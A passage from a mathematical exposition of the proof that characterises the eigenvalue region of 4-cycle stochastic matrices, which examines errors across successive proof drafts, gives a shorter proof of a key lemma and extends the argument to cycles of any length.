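- from 4F(π/2) upwards without limit, if 3m + M ≤ 2π.

In the second case, the only further condition on λ is a + b ≤ 1. In the tight regime, the maximum must also be at least 0.

### The error in Lemma 2 and its repair

The statement that Ψ has no upper limit if 3m + M ≤ 2π is Lemma 2 of Version A. The construction there is the one just described, but the reason given for the upper limit is wrong. To show that the three equal angles are below M, the draft uses the inequality

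u₁ ≤ (2π − M)/3.

The printed inequality is reversed. Since u₄ < M, we have 2π − u₄ > 2π − M, so u₁ > (2π − M)/3. If the printed inequality were true, u₁ would be below M for every u₄ below M, however far below.

The number λ = 0.9 + i is a counterexample. Its angles, in radians, are m ≈ 0.84 and M ≈ 1.67, so 3m + M ≈ 4.18 and the lemma applies. With u₄ = 1.2, the other three angles are each (2π − 1.2)/3 ≈ 1.69, which is above M, so the four angles are not in P. With u₄ = 1.6, the other three are each about 1.56, and the construction works.

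u₁ is below M only if u₄ is greater than 2π − 3M, so for 0.9 + i, u₄ must lie between about 1.27 and 1.67. The width of this range, 4M − 2π, is positive whenever M is greater than π/2, but it shrinks towards zero as M falls towards π/2, which is where Verbeken and colleagues locate the failure. The lemma's conclusion is therefore correct for 0.9 + i too, and the argument can be repaired by taking u₄ close enough to M.

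This repair first appears in Version C, whose Lemma 10 requires u₄ to be "sufficiently close to" M. Verbeken and colleagues say that Version B documents the repair, but the printed Version B does not contain it. Its Lemma 6 repeats the proof of Version A's Lemma 2 word for word apart from the equation number, including the reversed inequality.

Version D keeps that requirement but adds a false reason for it. Its Lemma 14 derives u₁ < M from the inequality (2π − m)/3 < M, which supposedly follows from M > π/2 and m > 0. For 0.9 + i, the left side is about 1.82 and M is 1.67. The draft labelled as final therefore has a correct construction with an incorrect justification, at the same step as the earlier error.

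Neither error affects the theorem. The drafts use this lemma only to show that points inside the region are eigenvalues, and all those points satisfy a + b < 1. The number 0.9 + i does not satisfy this inequality. It also lies outside the unit disc, so no row-stochastic matrix has it as an eigenvalue.

When a + b ≤ 1, the height b of λ is at most its horizontal distance 1 − a from 1. The direction from 1 to λ is then at least 135°, so M ≥ 3π/4. The three equal angles are always less than 2π/3, or 120°, because u₄ is positive, so they are below M for every permitted u₄. Version D's inequality also holds for these points, since (2π − m)/3 is less than 120° as well.

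Vagenende and colleagues still state the lemma, requiring u₄ to be close to M and omitting Version D's false inequality. They attribute both limits on u₁ to the hypothesis 3m + M ≤ 2π, although the upper limit also needs M > π/2. Nothing else in their paper depends on the lemma, because they reach the points inside the region by mixing one-loop matrices with the identity matrix. Verbeken and Ginis use the unbounded case in their criterion for longer cycles, and they prove both limits in full.

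## How the largest value produces the curve G = 0

In the tight regime, the largest value of Ψ is 3F(m) + F(U), where U = 2π − 3m. It depends on a and b only through the angles m and U. The proof connects this maximum to the curve G = 0 by expressing it in terms of a and b and factoring the result.

### The maximum in terms of a and b

The angle m belongs to a state that never waits, so F(m) = log(|λ − 0|/(1 − 0)) = log|λ|. Three of the four angles equal m, so together they contribute log|λ|³.

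For the fourth angle, the drafts' formula with x = a − 1 and y = b gives

F(U) = log(b/sin U) − log(b cot U + 1 − a).

The sine and cosine of U come from the cube of λ. Since λ has length |λ| and angle m, λ³ has length |λ|³ and angle 3m. Multiplying out gives λ³ = (a³ − 3ab²) + i(3a²b − b³), so

cos 3m = a(a² − 3b²)/|λ|³ and sin 3m = b(3a² − b²)/|λ|³.

These are the triple-angle formulas in terms of a and b. Because U = 2π − 3m, its cosine equals cos 3m and its sine equals −sin 3m. In the tight regime U lies between 0 and π, so sin U is positive, which means that b² > 3a². Dividing by b² − 3a² is therefore safe, and

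b/sin U = |λ|³/(b² − 3a²),

b cot U + 1 − a = [a(a² − 3b²) + (1 − a)(b² − 3a²)]/(b² − 3a²).

The expression in square brackets multiplies out to

N = 4a³ − 3a² − 4ab² + b².

The factor b² − 3a² cancels when we subtract the logarithms, leaving F(U) = log(|λ|³/N). Adding the other three terms gives

max Ψ = log(|λ|⁶/N).

The probability t of moving on at the one state where waiting is possible is b cot U + 1 − a. So t = N/(b² − 3a²), and N is positive throughout the tight regime. For the test point 0.05 + 0.5i, N = 0.193 and t = 0.193/0.2425 ≈ 0.796. The waiting probability is about 0.204, which matches the limit found earlier from the angles. For the same point, |λ|⁶ ≈ 0.0161, so log(0.0161/0.193) ≈ −2.48, which agrees with the maximum found before.

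The maximum is at least 0 exactly when |λ|⁶ ≥ N. It remains to connect this inequality with G.

### The identity |λ|⁶ − N = |λ − 1|²G

The whole proof rests on the identity

|λ|⁶ − N = |λ − 1|² G(a,b).

Since λ is not real, |λ − 1|² is positive, so the two sides can have the same sign only if |λ|⁶ − N and G have the same sign. Therefore, in the tight regime, the maximum of Ψ is at least 0 exactly when G ≥ 0.

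One way to prove the identity by hand is to compute the imaginary part of (λ⁴ − 1)(λ̄³ − 1) in two ways, where λ̄ = a − ib is the conjugate of λ. This product is a natural choice because the waiting probability of a one-loop matrix, (λ⁴ − 1)/(λ³ − 1), must be real.

The first calculation multiplies the brackets out:

(λ⁴ − 1)(λ̄³ − 1) = λ⁴λ̄³ − λ⁴ − λ̄³ + 1.

Because λλ̄ = |λ|², the first term is |λ|⁶λ, with imaginary part b|λ|⁶. The imaginary part of λ⁴ is 4ab(a² − b²), and that of λ̄³ is −b(3a² − b²). The total is

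b|λ|⁶ − 4ab(a² − b²) + b(3a² − b²) = b(|λ|⁶ − N).

The second calculation takes out the factor λ − 1 first. Let q = λ² + λ + 1. Then λ³ − 1 = (λ − 1)q and λ⁴ − 1 = (λ − 1)(λ³ + q), so

(λ⁴ − 1)(λ̄³ − 1) = |λ − 1|² (λ³q̄ + qq̄).

The term qq̄ = |q|² is real and doesn't affect the imaginary part. The other term is

λ³q̄ = λ³(λ̄² + λ̄ + 1) = |λ|⁴λ + |λ|²λ² + λ³.

Its three parts have the imaginary parts b|λ|⁴, 2ab|λ|² and b(3a² − b²), which add up to

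b(|λ|⁴ + 2a|λ|² + 3a² − b²).

The bracket equals G. In the definition G = (b² + a² + a)² + 2a² − b², the first term is (|λ|² + a)², which expands to |λ|⁴ + 2a|λ|² + a². So the second calculation gives b|λ − 1|²G. Setting the two results equal and dividing by b proves the identity.

At λ = 0.05 + 0.5i, the left side is 0.0161 − 0.193 ≈ −0.1769. The right side is the product of |λ − 1|² = 1.1525 and G ≈ −0.1535, which is also about −0.1769.

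Verbeken and Ginis use the same factoring for cycles of any length. Among the drafts that Verbeken and colleagues print, only Version D shows any working for the identity. It writes r for |λ|², which turns |λ − 1|² into r + 1 − 2a and G into r² + (2a − 1)r + 4a². In the product of these two polynomials the r² terms cancel, and what remains is

r³ + (4a − 1)r + 4a² − 8a³ = r³ − N.

This is shorter than the calculation with imaginary parts, but it requires guessing the factors first. Versions A, B and C state the result without the expansion, as does the proof paper by Vagenende and colleagues.

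### Why the theorem needs Lemma 4

So far, G matters only in the tight regime. By the theorem, G ≥ 0 for every nonreal eigenvalue, including those with 3m + M ≤ 2π, where Ψ has no maximum and the formula log(|λ|⁶/N) doesn't apply.

This gap could have been fatal to the conjecture. If 3m + M ≤ 2π, every nonreal λ with a ≥ 0 and a + b ≤ 1 is an eigenvalue of some 4-cycle matrix, whatever the value of G. A single point of this kind with G < 0 would have been a counterexample. Lemma 4 of Version A, which is Lemma 6.6 of the proof paper, excludes such points:

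*If b > 0, 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 and G(a,b) ≤ 0, then 3m + M > 2π.*

With this lemma, the proof that G ≥ 0 for every nonreal eigenvalue has two cases. If 3m + M ≤ 2π, then G is positive, because otherwise λ would be in the tight regime by the lemma. If 3m + M > 2π, then 0 is one of the values of Ψ, so the maximum is at least 0 and hence G ≥ 0. The test point 0.3 + 0.4i belongs to the first case, and its G is positive.

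Verbeken and Ginis don't need Lemma 4 because their criterion keeps the condition on the angles. For four states, their criterion is that a nonreal point with a ≥ 0 and a + b ≤ 1 is an eigenvalue exactly when 3m + M ≤ 2π or G ≥ 0. Lemma 4 shows that the first condition implies the second, so the angle condition can be dropped. This leaves the purely algebraic description of the region that Ran and Teng conjectured.

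### The proof of Lemma 4

The published proof starts by treating G as a quadratic in s = b²:

G = s² + (2a² + 2a − 1)s + (a² + a)² + 2a².

Its discriminant is (1 − 6a)(1 + 2a), so for a ≥ 0 it has real roots only if a ≤ 1/6, as noted earlier. Because the coefficient of s² is positive, G can be 0 or negative only if s lies between these roots. The smaller root is

s₋ = [1 − 2a − 2a² − √((1 − 6a)(1 + 2a))]/2,

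so G ≤ 0 implies b² ≥ s₋.

The case a = 0 needs a separate argument because the next steps use the slope b/a. If a = 0, then m = π/2 and M = π − arctan b, so 3m + M = 5π/2 − arctan b. This is greater than 2π because an arctangent is always less than π/2.

For a > 0, the next step is to show that b² > 3a². It is enough that s₋ > 3a², which rearranges to

1 − 2a − 8a² > √((1 − 6a)(1 + 2a)).

The square of the left side exceeds the square of the right side by 32a³ + 64a⁴, which is positive. So b/a is greater than √3, and m is greater than π/3.

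This bound on m makes it possible to replace the condition on angles with one on tangents. Let θ = arctan(b/(1 − a)), so that M = π − θ. Then 3m + M > 2π means that 3m > π + θ. Both 3m and π + θ lie between π and 3π/2, where the tangent is strictly increasing. The condition is therefore equivalent to

tan 3m > b/(1 − a).

Dividing the formula for sin 3m by the one for cos 3m gives tan 3m = b(b² − 3a²)/(a(3b² − a²)). All the factors are positive, so we can cancel b and cross-multiply:

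(1 − a)(b² − 3a²) > a(3b² − a²).

Moving everything to the left gives N > 0, with the same N as in the formula for the maximum.

The last step compares roots. For a fixed a, N = (1 − 4a)b² + 4a³ − 3a² increases with b², because a is less than 1/4. It is 0 when b² equals

s₀ = a²(3 − 4a)/(1 − 4a).

Since b² ≥ s₋, it is enough to show that s₋ > s₀. Clearing denominators turns this into

1 − 6a + 16a³ > (1 − 4a)√((1 − 6a)(1 + 2a)).

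If we square both sides, every term up to a⁴ cancels, and the left square exceeds the right by exactly 256a⁶. So N > 0, and λ is in the tight regime.

The margin is very small when a is small. For a = 0.05, the thresholds are:

| b² | b | What happens as b increases past this value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.007500 | 0.08660 | m exceeds 60° |
| 0.008750 | 0.09354 | N becomes positive and the tight regime begins |
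| 0.008752 | 0.09355 | G becomes negative |
| 0.886248 | 0.94141 | G becomes positive again |

The second and third thresholds differ by about 0.02 per cent in b². Near the origin, their curves would look like one on a plot, and a rough estimate would not show which comes first, so the algebra has to be exact.

All four drafts and the proof paper contain a small error at the other end of the range. They give the bound a < 1/6, but a = 1/6 is also possible. It occurs at λ = (1 + i√11)/6, the rightmost point of the curve G = 0. There N = |λ|⁶ = 1/27, b² = 11a², and 3m + M is about 366°, so the lemma holds at this point too.

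### The three obligations

Lemma 4 took a disproportionate share of the iteration time, according to Verbeken and colleagues. It needed no new idea after the first draft, but one unnoticed error of sign or branch anywhere in the chain could have invalidated it. They wrote the lemma out in full as a Lamport-style proof, with each step and its dependencies explicit, and opened a separate thread in which the model acted as referee. Its task was to find silent errors and not to propose new structure. The thread largely confirmed the argument, and it surfaced three obligations that earlier drafts had left implicit:

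- **The range of a.** The discriminant alone gives −1/2 ≤ a ≤ 1/6. The proof has to combine this explicitly with a ≥ 0, which is already known.
- **The branch of the tangent.** The tangent repeats every 180°, so comparing two tangents compares the angles only if both lie on the same increasing branch. For 0.3 + 0.1i, tan 3m ≈ 1.44 is well above b/(1 − a) ≈ 0.14, yet 3m + M is only about 227°. In this case 3m is about 55°, so it isn't between 180° and 270°. The proof must fix the interval once, before using the tangent.
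- **Signs before squaring or cross-multiplying.** Squaring an inequality can change its truth if one side is negative, and multiplying by a negative denominator reverses it. Each such step needs a line showing that the relevant quantities are positive.

The comparison of s₋ with s₀ is an example of the last of these. The goal is to show that p > w, where p = 1 − 6a + 16a³ and w = (1 − 4a)√((1 − 6a)(1 + 2a)).

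Since p² − w² = 256a⁶ > 0, we have p² > w². This does not imply p > w without a sign check. For example, (−5)² > 3², but −5 < 3.

For 0 < a < 1/6, the numbers 1 − 6a, 16a³ and 1 − 4a are all positive, so p and w are positive. Therefore p² > w² implies p > w.

Versions A and B check that 1 − 4a is positive before multiplying by it, but they don't check the sign of p. Their conclusion is still right because p is positive wherever they use it. They handle the tangent correctly by subtracting π from 3m and comparing angles between 0 and π/2.

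The two drafts also contain a harmless mismatch in the proof that b² > 3a². They write the difference s₋ − 3a² as

1/2 − a − 4a² − ½√((1 − 6a)(1 + 2a))

and state that the squares of its two parts differ by 32a³(2a + 1). That constant belongs to the doubled expression, 1 − 2a − 8a² minus the whole square root. For the expression as printed, the difference is a quarter of that, 8a³(2a + 1). Only its sign matters, and both are positive.

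Verbeken and colleagues responded to the referee's list by rearranging the lemma into very small steps that first check the signs, then transform the inequality, and only then square or cross-multiply. They report that this made the lemma checkable line by line and kept later rewrites from reintroducing errors. Among the printed drafts, only Version D has this form. Version C reduces Lemma 4 to a few lines, which state that b² > 3a² without proof and refer to an "algebraic expansion" for the comparison of roots.

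The proof paper drops some of the added lines. Vagenende and colleagues keep the condition a ≥ 0 and note that the factors are positive before they cross-multiply. But they state both squaring steps as equivalences without checking signs, and they take tangents without naming the interval. These gaps are easy to fill and don't affect the result.

### A shorter proof of the lemma

Most of this algebra was avoidable. The identity gives a proof of Lemma 4 that needs no discriminant, square root or comparison of roots.

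Suppose that G ≤ 0. The expanded form G = |λ|⁴ + 2a|λ|² + 3a² − b² shows that

b² ≥ |λ|⁴ + 2a|λ|² + 3a² > 3a².

The identity, rearranged, gives

N = |λ|⁶ − |λ − 1|²G ≥ |λ|⁶ > 0.

The longer proof establishes these two facts, and the tangent argument then finishes the proof as before. The missing point at a = 1/6 needs no separate treatment.

Even the tangent is unnecessary. For four states, the trigonometric formulas of Verbeken and Ginis reduce to

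N = |λ|² sin(3m + M)/sin(M − m).

If b² > 3a² and a ≥ 0, then π/3 < m ≤ π/2, so 3m + M lies between 4π/3 and 5π/2. In that range, sin(3m + M) is positive only when 3m + M > 2π. Since sin(M − m) is positive, N > 0 implies 3m + M > 2π.

The number 256a⁶ also follows from the identity. As a quadratic in r = |λ|², G is r² + (2a − 1)r + 4a², so the product of its two roots is 4a². At each root G = 0, so the identity gives N = r³. The product of the two values of N is therefore (4a²)³ = 64a⁶. In the squaring step, p − w and p + w are twice these values, so their product, p² − w², is 4 × 64a⁶ = 256a⁶.

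The four drafts and the proof paper don't use this route, and all of them put Lemma 4 before the identity. When versions A, B and C compute the maximum, they leave N unexpanded as a(a² − 3b²) + (1 − a)(b² − 3a²), which makes it hard to see that N is the polynomial from the lemma. Version D states that the two are the same but keeps the comparison of roots. The referee thread was meant to find errors in an existing argument, which may be why nobody noticed that a later step made most of that argument redundant.

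## Finding a matrix for every point of the region

Every nonreal eigenvalue of a 4-cycle matrix satisfies a ≥ 0, a + b ≤ 1 and G ≥ 0, but the true spectral region could still be smaller than the one these inequalities describe. K4, for example, also contains every such eigenvalue and is larger than the true region. To complete the theorem, the proof finds a 4-cycle matrix for each nonreal point that satisfies the inequalities, first on the two edges and then between them.

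### The right edge

Suppose that all four states move on with the same probability x. The product equation becomes

(λ − 1 + x)⁴ = x⁴,

so λ − 1 + x must be x times 1, i, −1 or −i. The eigenvalues of this uniform matrix are therefore 1, 1 − 2x and the nonreal pair 1 − x ± ix. As x falls from 1 towards 0, the number 1 − x + ix moves along the line a + b = 1 from i towards 1, and so every nonreal point of the right edge is an eigenvalue.

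### The left curve

In a one-loop matrix only one state can wait, with probability α. The product equation is then

λ³(λ − α) = 1 − α, which gives α = (λ⁴ − 1)/(λ³ − 1).

The division is valid because λ³ = 1 would reduce the equation to λ − α = 1 − α, which gives λ = 1. Version D, the last draft that Verbeken and colleagues print, instead justifies the division with the claim that λ³ ≠ 1 for every nonreal λ. This is false for the two nonreal cube roots of unity, though neither is an eigenvalue of a one-loop matrix.

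Since α is a probability, the quotient must be real. Multiplying its numerator and denominator by the conjugate of λ³ − 1 produces the same product that proved the factorization identity, and so

Im α = b |λ − 1|² G(a,b) / |λ³ − 1|².

Every factor except G is positive, so the quotient is real exactly when G = 0. All nonreal eigenvalues of one-loop matrices therefore lie on the curve.

For α = 1/2, the equation becomes (λ − 1)(2λ³ + λ² + λ + 1) = 0. Its solutions are 1, about −0.739, and the pair 0.1195 ± 0.8138i. For this pair |λ|² ≈ 0.6766, and

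G ≈ (0.6766 + 0.1195)² + 2 × 0.1195² − 0.8138² ≈ 0.6338 + 0.0286 − 0.6623,

which is 0 up to rounding.

The proof must still show that every point of the curve between i and 0 is an eigenvalue of a one-loop matrix. As Verbeken and Ginis point out, a real α need not lie between 0 and 1. For example, G is also 0 at about −0.420 + 0.606i, where the formula gives α = 2.

Version A rules this out for points with a ≥ 0 by going back to the angles. If G = 0, then λ is in the tight regime by Lemma 4, and the maximum of Ψ is 0. The angles (U, m, m, m) reach that maximum, so the one-loop matrix they belong to has the eigenvalue λ. Its α lies in [0, 1) because U lies in [m, M), and

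1 − α = |λ|⁶/(b² − 3a²).

In the example, this is 0.3097/0.6195 ≈ 0.5, as it should be.

This argument is also in Version B, but not in Versions C and D or the proof paper. Vagenende and colleagues instead follow the nonreal eigenvalue as α rises from 0 towards 1. It starts at i, stays on the curve and tends to 0, so they conclude that it covers the whole curve. Two facts are missing from their account:

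- **The nonreal pair exists for every α.** Apart from 1, the eigenvalues are the roots of λ³ + c(λ² + λ + 1), where c = 1 − α. The derivative of this cubic, 3λ² + 2cλ + c, has the negative discriminant 4c(c − 3), so the cubic always increases and has only one real root. Versions A, B and D include this step.
- **The curve has no side branches on which a point could be missed.** Dividing G by |λ|² gives |λ|² + 2|λ| cos m + 4 cos²m − 1. For a fixed direction m of at most 90°, this increases with |λ|, so the curve has at most one point in each direction. It has exactly one if m is greater than 60°.

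The eigenvalue's direction changes continuously from 90° towards 60°, so the eigenvalue passes through every point of the curve. It never reaches 0, because λ = 0 would require α = 1.

### Why these two kinds of matrix form the edges

On the right edge, the minimum of Ψ is 0, and only a uniform matrix reaches it. On the left curve, the maximum of Ψ is 0, so only a one-loop matrix has the eigenvalue λ, although the loop can be at any of the four states. Between these two edges, Ψ takes both negative and positive values.

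The time the chain takes to complete a lap follows a similar pattern. If a visit to a state lasts s steps on average, its length has variance s² − s by Verbeken and Ginis's formulas. The variance of the lap time is the sum of the four visits' variances. For a fixed average lap time, this sum is smallest when the chain waits equally long on average in all four states, and largest when it waits in only one. This follows from the same two inequalities that bound Ψ.

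When a lap takes eight steps on average, the uniform matrix has waiting probability 0.5 and a lap-time variance of 8. The one-loop matrix has α = 0.8 and a lap-time variance of 20. The nonreal eigenvalues have absolute value about 0.71 for the uniform matrix and about 0.61 for the one-loop matrix, so the oscillation fades more slowly in the uniform chain, which has more regular laps.

### Interior points from the sign of Ψ

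Now let λ be an interior point, with b > 0, a ≥ 0, a + b < 1 and G > 0. All four drafts find a matrix for λ by showing that Ψ takes both negative and positive values on P.

Ψ is smallest when all four angles are right angles, and its value there is negative because a + b < 1. Ψ also takes positive values, because it is either unbounded above or has a maximum that is positive when G > 0. Since P is connected and Ψ is continuous, Ψ is 0 somewhere on P, and the angles at that point give the four waiting probabilities.

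Version D makes the last step more concrete. It draws a straight line segment inside P from the four right angles to a point where Ψ is positive, then applies the intermediate value theorem along it. Because Ψ is convex, it is 0 only once on this segment, so repeatedly halving the segment would find the angles to any accuracy.

### Interior points from mixing with the identity

Vagenende and colleagues use a different argument, based on the mixing that Ran and Teng had already noticed. Take a 4-cycle matrix A with eigenvalue μ, and a number l greater than 0 and at most 1. In the mixed matrix

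(1 − l)I + lA,

the chain follows A with probability l at each step and otherwise stays where it is. This is again a 4-cycle matrix, with waiting probabilities 1 − l(1 − α_k), all below 1. If Av = μv, then the mixed matrix multiplies v by

1 − l + lμ = 1 + l(μ − 1).

This number lies a fraction l of the way along the segment from 1 to μ, so lowering l moves the eigenvalue straight towards 1.

The spectral region therefore contains the segment from 1 to any of its points, so it is star-convex with centre 1. According to Johnson and colleagues, the regions for unrestricted row-stochastic matrices are also star-convex with centre 0. The 4-cycle region is not star-convex with centre 0, since it contains i but not 0.5i.

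The unrestricted chain with eigenvalue 0.05 + 0.5i shows why. Its matrix is 0.55 times the uniform matrix with eigenvalue (1 + 10i)/11 plus 0.45 times the matrix whose entries are all 1/4. This mixing multiplies the eigenvalue by 0.55 but also makes every transition possible.

For an interior point λ, the ray from 1 through λ meets the left curve at a point μ beyond λ. Some one-loop matrix has the eigenvalue μ, and a suitable weighted average of that matrix and the identity has the eigenvalue λ.

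The road map near the start of Vagenende and colleagues' paper still describes the other argument, which uses the sign of Ψ and the connectedness of P. They also still prove that P is connected, although they don't use this later in the paper.

### Why the ray meets the curve

Vagenende and colleagues state without argument that the ray from 1 through λ meets the left curve. The reason is that on the imaginary axis, G(0,b) = b⁴ − b² is negative for b between 0 and 1. An interior point has G > 0 and b < 1, so it cannot lie on the axis, and a is positive.

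The ray continues left past λ and reaches the imaginary axis at height b/(1 − a). This height is between 0 and 1 because a + b < 1, so G is negative there. Since G is continuous and positive at λ, it is 0 at some point μ in between. This point has positive real and imaginary parts, so it belongs to the left curve.

The same fraction, b/(1 − a), appears in the argument from the sign of Ψ. Ψ is negative at four right angles exactly when the ray reaches the imaginary axis below i.

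### A matrix for 0.3 + 0.4i

For λ = 0.3 + 0.4i, the ray consists of the points

1 − 0.7τ + 0.4τi,

with τ = 1 at λ. It reaches the imaginary axis at height 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.571, where G ≈ −0.22. At λ itself G is about 0.32. Solving G = 0 numerically between these points gives τ ≈ 1.1952, so the ray meets the curve at

μ ≈ 0.163 + 0.478i.

The formula for 1 − α gives about 0.112, so the one-loop matrix for μ has α ≈ 0.888. To bring the eigenvalue back to λ, take l = 1/τ ≈ 0.837. The state that can wait in the one-loop matrix now has waiting probability 1 − 0.837 × 0.112 ≈ 0.906. Each of the others has 1 − 0.837 ≈ 0.163. The mixed matrix is

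```
  0.906   0.094   0       0
  0       0.163   0.837   0
  0       0       0.163   0.837
  0.837   0       0       0.163
```

With unrounded entries, both sides of the product equation equal about 0.0549.

Apart from the numbering of the states, this is the matrix found earlier by moving one angle towards M. Both constructions give three states the same waiting probability and the fourth a larger one. Along angles of this kind, Ψ rises steadily from its minimum at four right angles, so it can be 0 only once, which is why the two constructions agree.

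The mixing argument makes it easier to construct a matrix because, once the left curve is known, it requires finding only one root of a polynomial and no maximum or minimum of Ψ. The argument from the sign of Ψ gives more information about which other matrices work. Near the four angles that give a matrix for an interior point λ, Ψ is 0 on a whole surface, so infinitely many 4-cycle matrices have the eigenvalue λ. For example, the matrix with waiting probabilities of about 0.870, 0.436, 0 and 0 also has the eigenvalue 0.3 + 0.4i.

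### From the theorem to the conjecture

Ran and Teng conjectured the strict inequalities a > 0 and G > 0 for positive waiting probabilities, while the theorem has weak ones. Vagenende and colleagues don't write out the step from weak to strict, but their lemmas are enough to prove it.

A state's angle equals m only if its waiting probability is 0, so if all four waiting probabilities are positive, all four angles are greater than m. The angles add up to 2π, so 4m < 2π. Hence m < π/2, and a > 0.

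If 3m + M ≤ 2π, then G > 0 by Lemma 4. In the tight regime, Ψ reaches its maximum only at rearrangements of (U, m, m, m). Ψ is 0 at the angles of the given matrix because λ is an eigenvalue. These angles are not a rearrangement of (U, m, m, m), so the maximum is greater than 0, and therefore G > 0.

The conjecture also requires λ to lie in K4, as every eigenvalue of a 4×4 row-stochastic matrix does. The inequality a + b ≤ 1 cannot be replaced by a + b < 1, because uniform matrices with positive waiting probabilities have eigenvalues on the line a + b = 1.

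The converse also holds for positive waiting probabilities. For an interior point, l is less than 1, so the mixed matrix has only positive waiting probabilities. On the right edge, the uniform matrix has waiting probability a, which is positive except at i. The nonreal eigenvalues of Ran and Teng's original matrices therefore fill the nonreal part of their conjectured region.

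## The same argument for cycles of any length

Ran and Teng determined the spectral region for a ring of three states, and Vagenende and colleagues did so for a ring of four. In June 2026, Verbeken and Ginis determined it for rings of every length from three states up, in a paper they revised in September. Most of the four-state argument applies unchanged, but on a longer ring the angles can add up to more than one full turn.

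### Several possible sums of angles

The product equation now has n factors on each side:

(λ − α₁)(λ − α₂)⋯(λ − α_n) = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)⋯(1 − α_n).

Each waiting probability again corresponds to an angle from m up to but not including M, and the values of F must add up to 0. F is the same function as before because it comes from a single factor of the equation. Since F is convex, n equal angles have the smallest sum. The largest sum comes from lowering all angles but one to m, provided that the remaining angle stays below M. These two extremes again correspond to the uniform matrices and the one-loop matrices, respectively.

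Each angle is less than π, so n angles add up to less than nπ. For four states, the sum can therefore only be 2π. For five or six states it can be 2π or 4π, and for seven or eight it can also be 6π. In general the sum is 2πk, where k is a positive whole number below n/2, and each k gives a branch of the problem.

Here k is the number of times the eigenvector's entries turn around 0 during one lap of the ring. For example, the eigenvalues of a six-state ring with no waiting include the complex numbers of length 1 at angles 60° and 120°. The first has k = 1 and a period of six steps, while the second has k = 2 and a period of three steps, so its oscillation repeats twice per lap.

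Every branch has its own version of the four-state conditions. Let θ_k = 2πk/n, the average of the n angles, and U_k = 2πk − (n − 1)m, the angle that remains if all the others equal m. Then λ is an eigenvalue on branch k exactly when

- m ≤ θ_k,
- M ≥ π/2 + πk/n, and
- either M ≤ U_k or (n − 1)F(m) + F(U_k) ≥ 0.

The condition on M comes from Jensen's inequality. Geometrically, it means that λ lies on or below the line from 1 to the root of unity in the direction θ_k.

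### Why only one branch matters

A number belongs to the spectral region if it satisfies the conditions for at least one k. The branches overlap, and a long ring has many pairs of boundary curves to compare. Verbeken and Ginis avoid these comparisons by fixing M, which means looking along a single ray from 1.

On such a ray, the eigenvalues of branch k fill a segment from 1 to some farthest point. Moving outwards increases m, so the branch with the largest m at its farthest point reaches furthest. For branch k, m at that point is greater than (2k − 1)π/(n − 1) and at most 2πk/n. These ranges do not overlap and increase with k. For five states, for example, they run from 45° to 72° for k = 1 and from 135° to 144° for k = 2.

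So among the branches that satisfy the condition on M, the one with the largest k contains all the others on that ray. Its number is

k = n(M/π − 1/2), rounded down.

If this is 0, then λ is not an eigenvalue. Otherwise, λ is an eigenvalue exactly when m ≤ θ_k and at least one of the following holds:

M ≤ U_k, or H_n(λ) = Im[(λⁿ − 1)(λ̄ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)] ≥ 0.

H_n replaces the maximum of the sum because both have the same sign when M > U_k.

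Whether the test point 0.05 + 0.5i, with m ≈ 84.3° and M ≈ 152.2°, can be an eigenvalue depends on the number of states n. It cannot be one for four states. It cannot be one for five states either, because k is 1 and m exceeds θ₁ = 72°. For six states, k is 2, θ₂ = 120° and U₂ ≈ 298.6°, and the point can be an eigenvalue. One six-state ring with this eigenvalue has a waiting probability of about 0.765 at one state and 0.283 at each of the others.

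Two different waiting probabilities are always enough. For every nonreal eigenvalue in the region, Verbeken and Ginis mix a one-loop matrix with the identity to construct a matrix in which all states but one have the same waiting probability.

### The four-state theorem as a special case

For n = 4, the only possible branch is k = 1. The condition M ≥ 135° means that b is at most 1 − a, so a + b ≤ 1. The condition m ≤ 90° means that a ≥ 0. Finally, H₄ equals b|λ − 1|²G, so the last condition is

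3m + M ≤ 2π or G ≥ 0.

This is the four-state theorem except for the alternative 3m + M ≤ 2π. That alternative already implies G > 0, by Lemma 6.6 of the paper by Vagenende and colleagues (Lemma 4 in Version A). Verbeken and Ginis don't prove this lemma, so their paper provides no second check of it.

The corresponding lemma for five states is false. A uniform five-state ring with waiting probability 1/2 has the eigenvalue 0.095 + 0.294i, which has length cos 72° and direction 72°. H₅ is about −0.009 at this point, so describing the five-state region by H₅ ≥ 0 would exclude an actual eigenvalue. Ran and Teng's problem was unusually simple in this respect, because a single polynomial inequality could replace the condition on the angles.

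The confidence that the general theorem adds to the four-state one depends on which steps their proofs share. Verbeken and Ginis give new proofs of the product equation, the correspondence between probabilities and angles, and both limits of the sum, without using the faulty arctangent formula. Neither their proof nor the finished four-state proof uses Karpelevich's theorem.

The two proofs still share the reduction to angles and the use of convexity, and a mistake in either idea could affect both. They also share an author, Verbeken, and Ginis was an author of the process paper. In their acknowledgements, Verbeken and Ginis say they developed the general argument independently but are "heavily indebted to the earlier result". They disclose that ChatGPT 5.5 helped with proof organisation, exposition, typesetting and plotting code, and that ChatGPT 6 Astra helped with rewriting. They reviewed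 the mathematical arguments and take responsibility for them.

The three-state case is a more independent check on the general theorem, because the earlier result came from outside the Brussels group. Dividing H₃ by b|λ − 1|² gives a² + b² + 2a, which is 0 on the circle that Ran and Teng had already found as the left edge of the three-state region, so the two results agree.

### The boundary for five and six states

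For four states, the upper boundary consists of one straight segment and one curve. For five states, it has four pieces, which lead from 1 to 0:

- a straight segment from 1 to 0.309 + 0.951i, the root of unity at 72°;
- a curve of one-loop eigenvalues from there to about 0.217 + 0.254i;
- a straight segment from that point to −0.809 + 0.588i, the root of unity at 144°;
- another curve of one-loop eigenvalues from there to 0.

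The point 0.217 + 0.254i is the bottom of a deep notch between the two roots of unity. The straight segment on its left is part of the line from 1 to the root at 144°. The rest of that line, between 1 and the notch, lies inside the region, as does the continuation of the first curve from the notch to 0.

Two very different chains have the eigenvalue at the bottom of the notch. One is a one-loop chain whose waiting state stays put with probability about 0.990. The other is a uniform chain in which every state stays put with probability about 0.567. The eigenvector turns once per lap in the one-loop chain and twice in the uniform one.

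The six-state boundary has the same four kinds of piece, with the roots of unity at 60° and 120° and the notch at about 0.389 + 0.353i. With seven or eight states, there are three branches and six pieces.

For even n, the real eigenvalues fill the interval from −1 to 1, but for odd n they are only the numbers greater than 0 and at most 1. The right side of the product equation is always positive. If n is odd and λ is zero or negative, the product of the factors λ − α_k cannot be positive, because there are an odd number of them and none is positive.

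### The smallest rates that produce an oscillation

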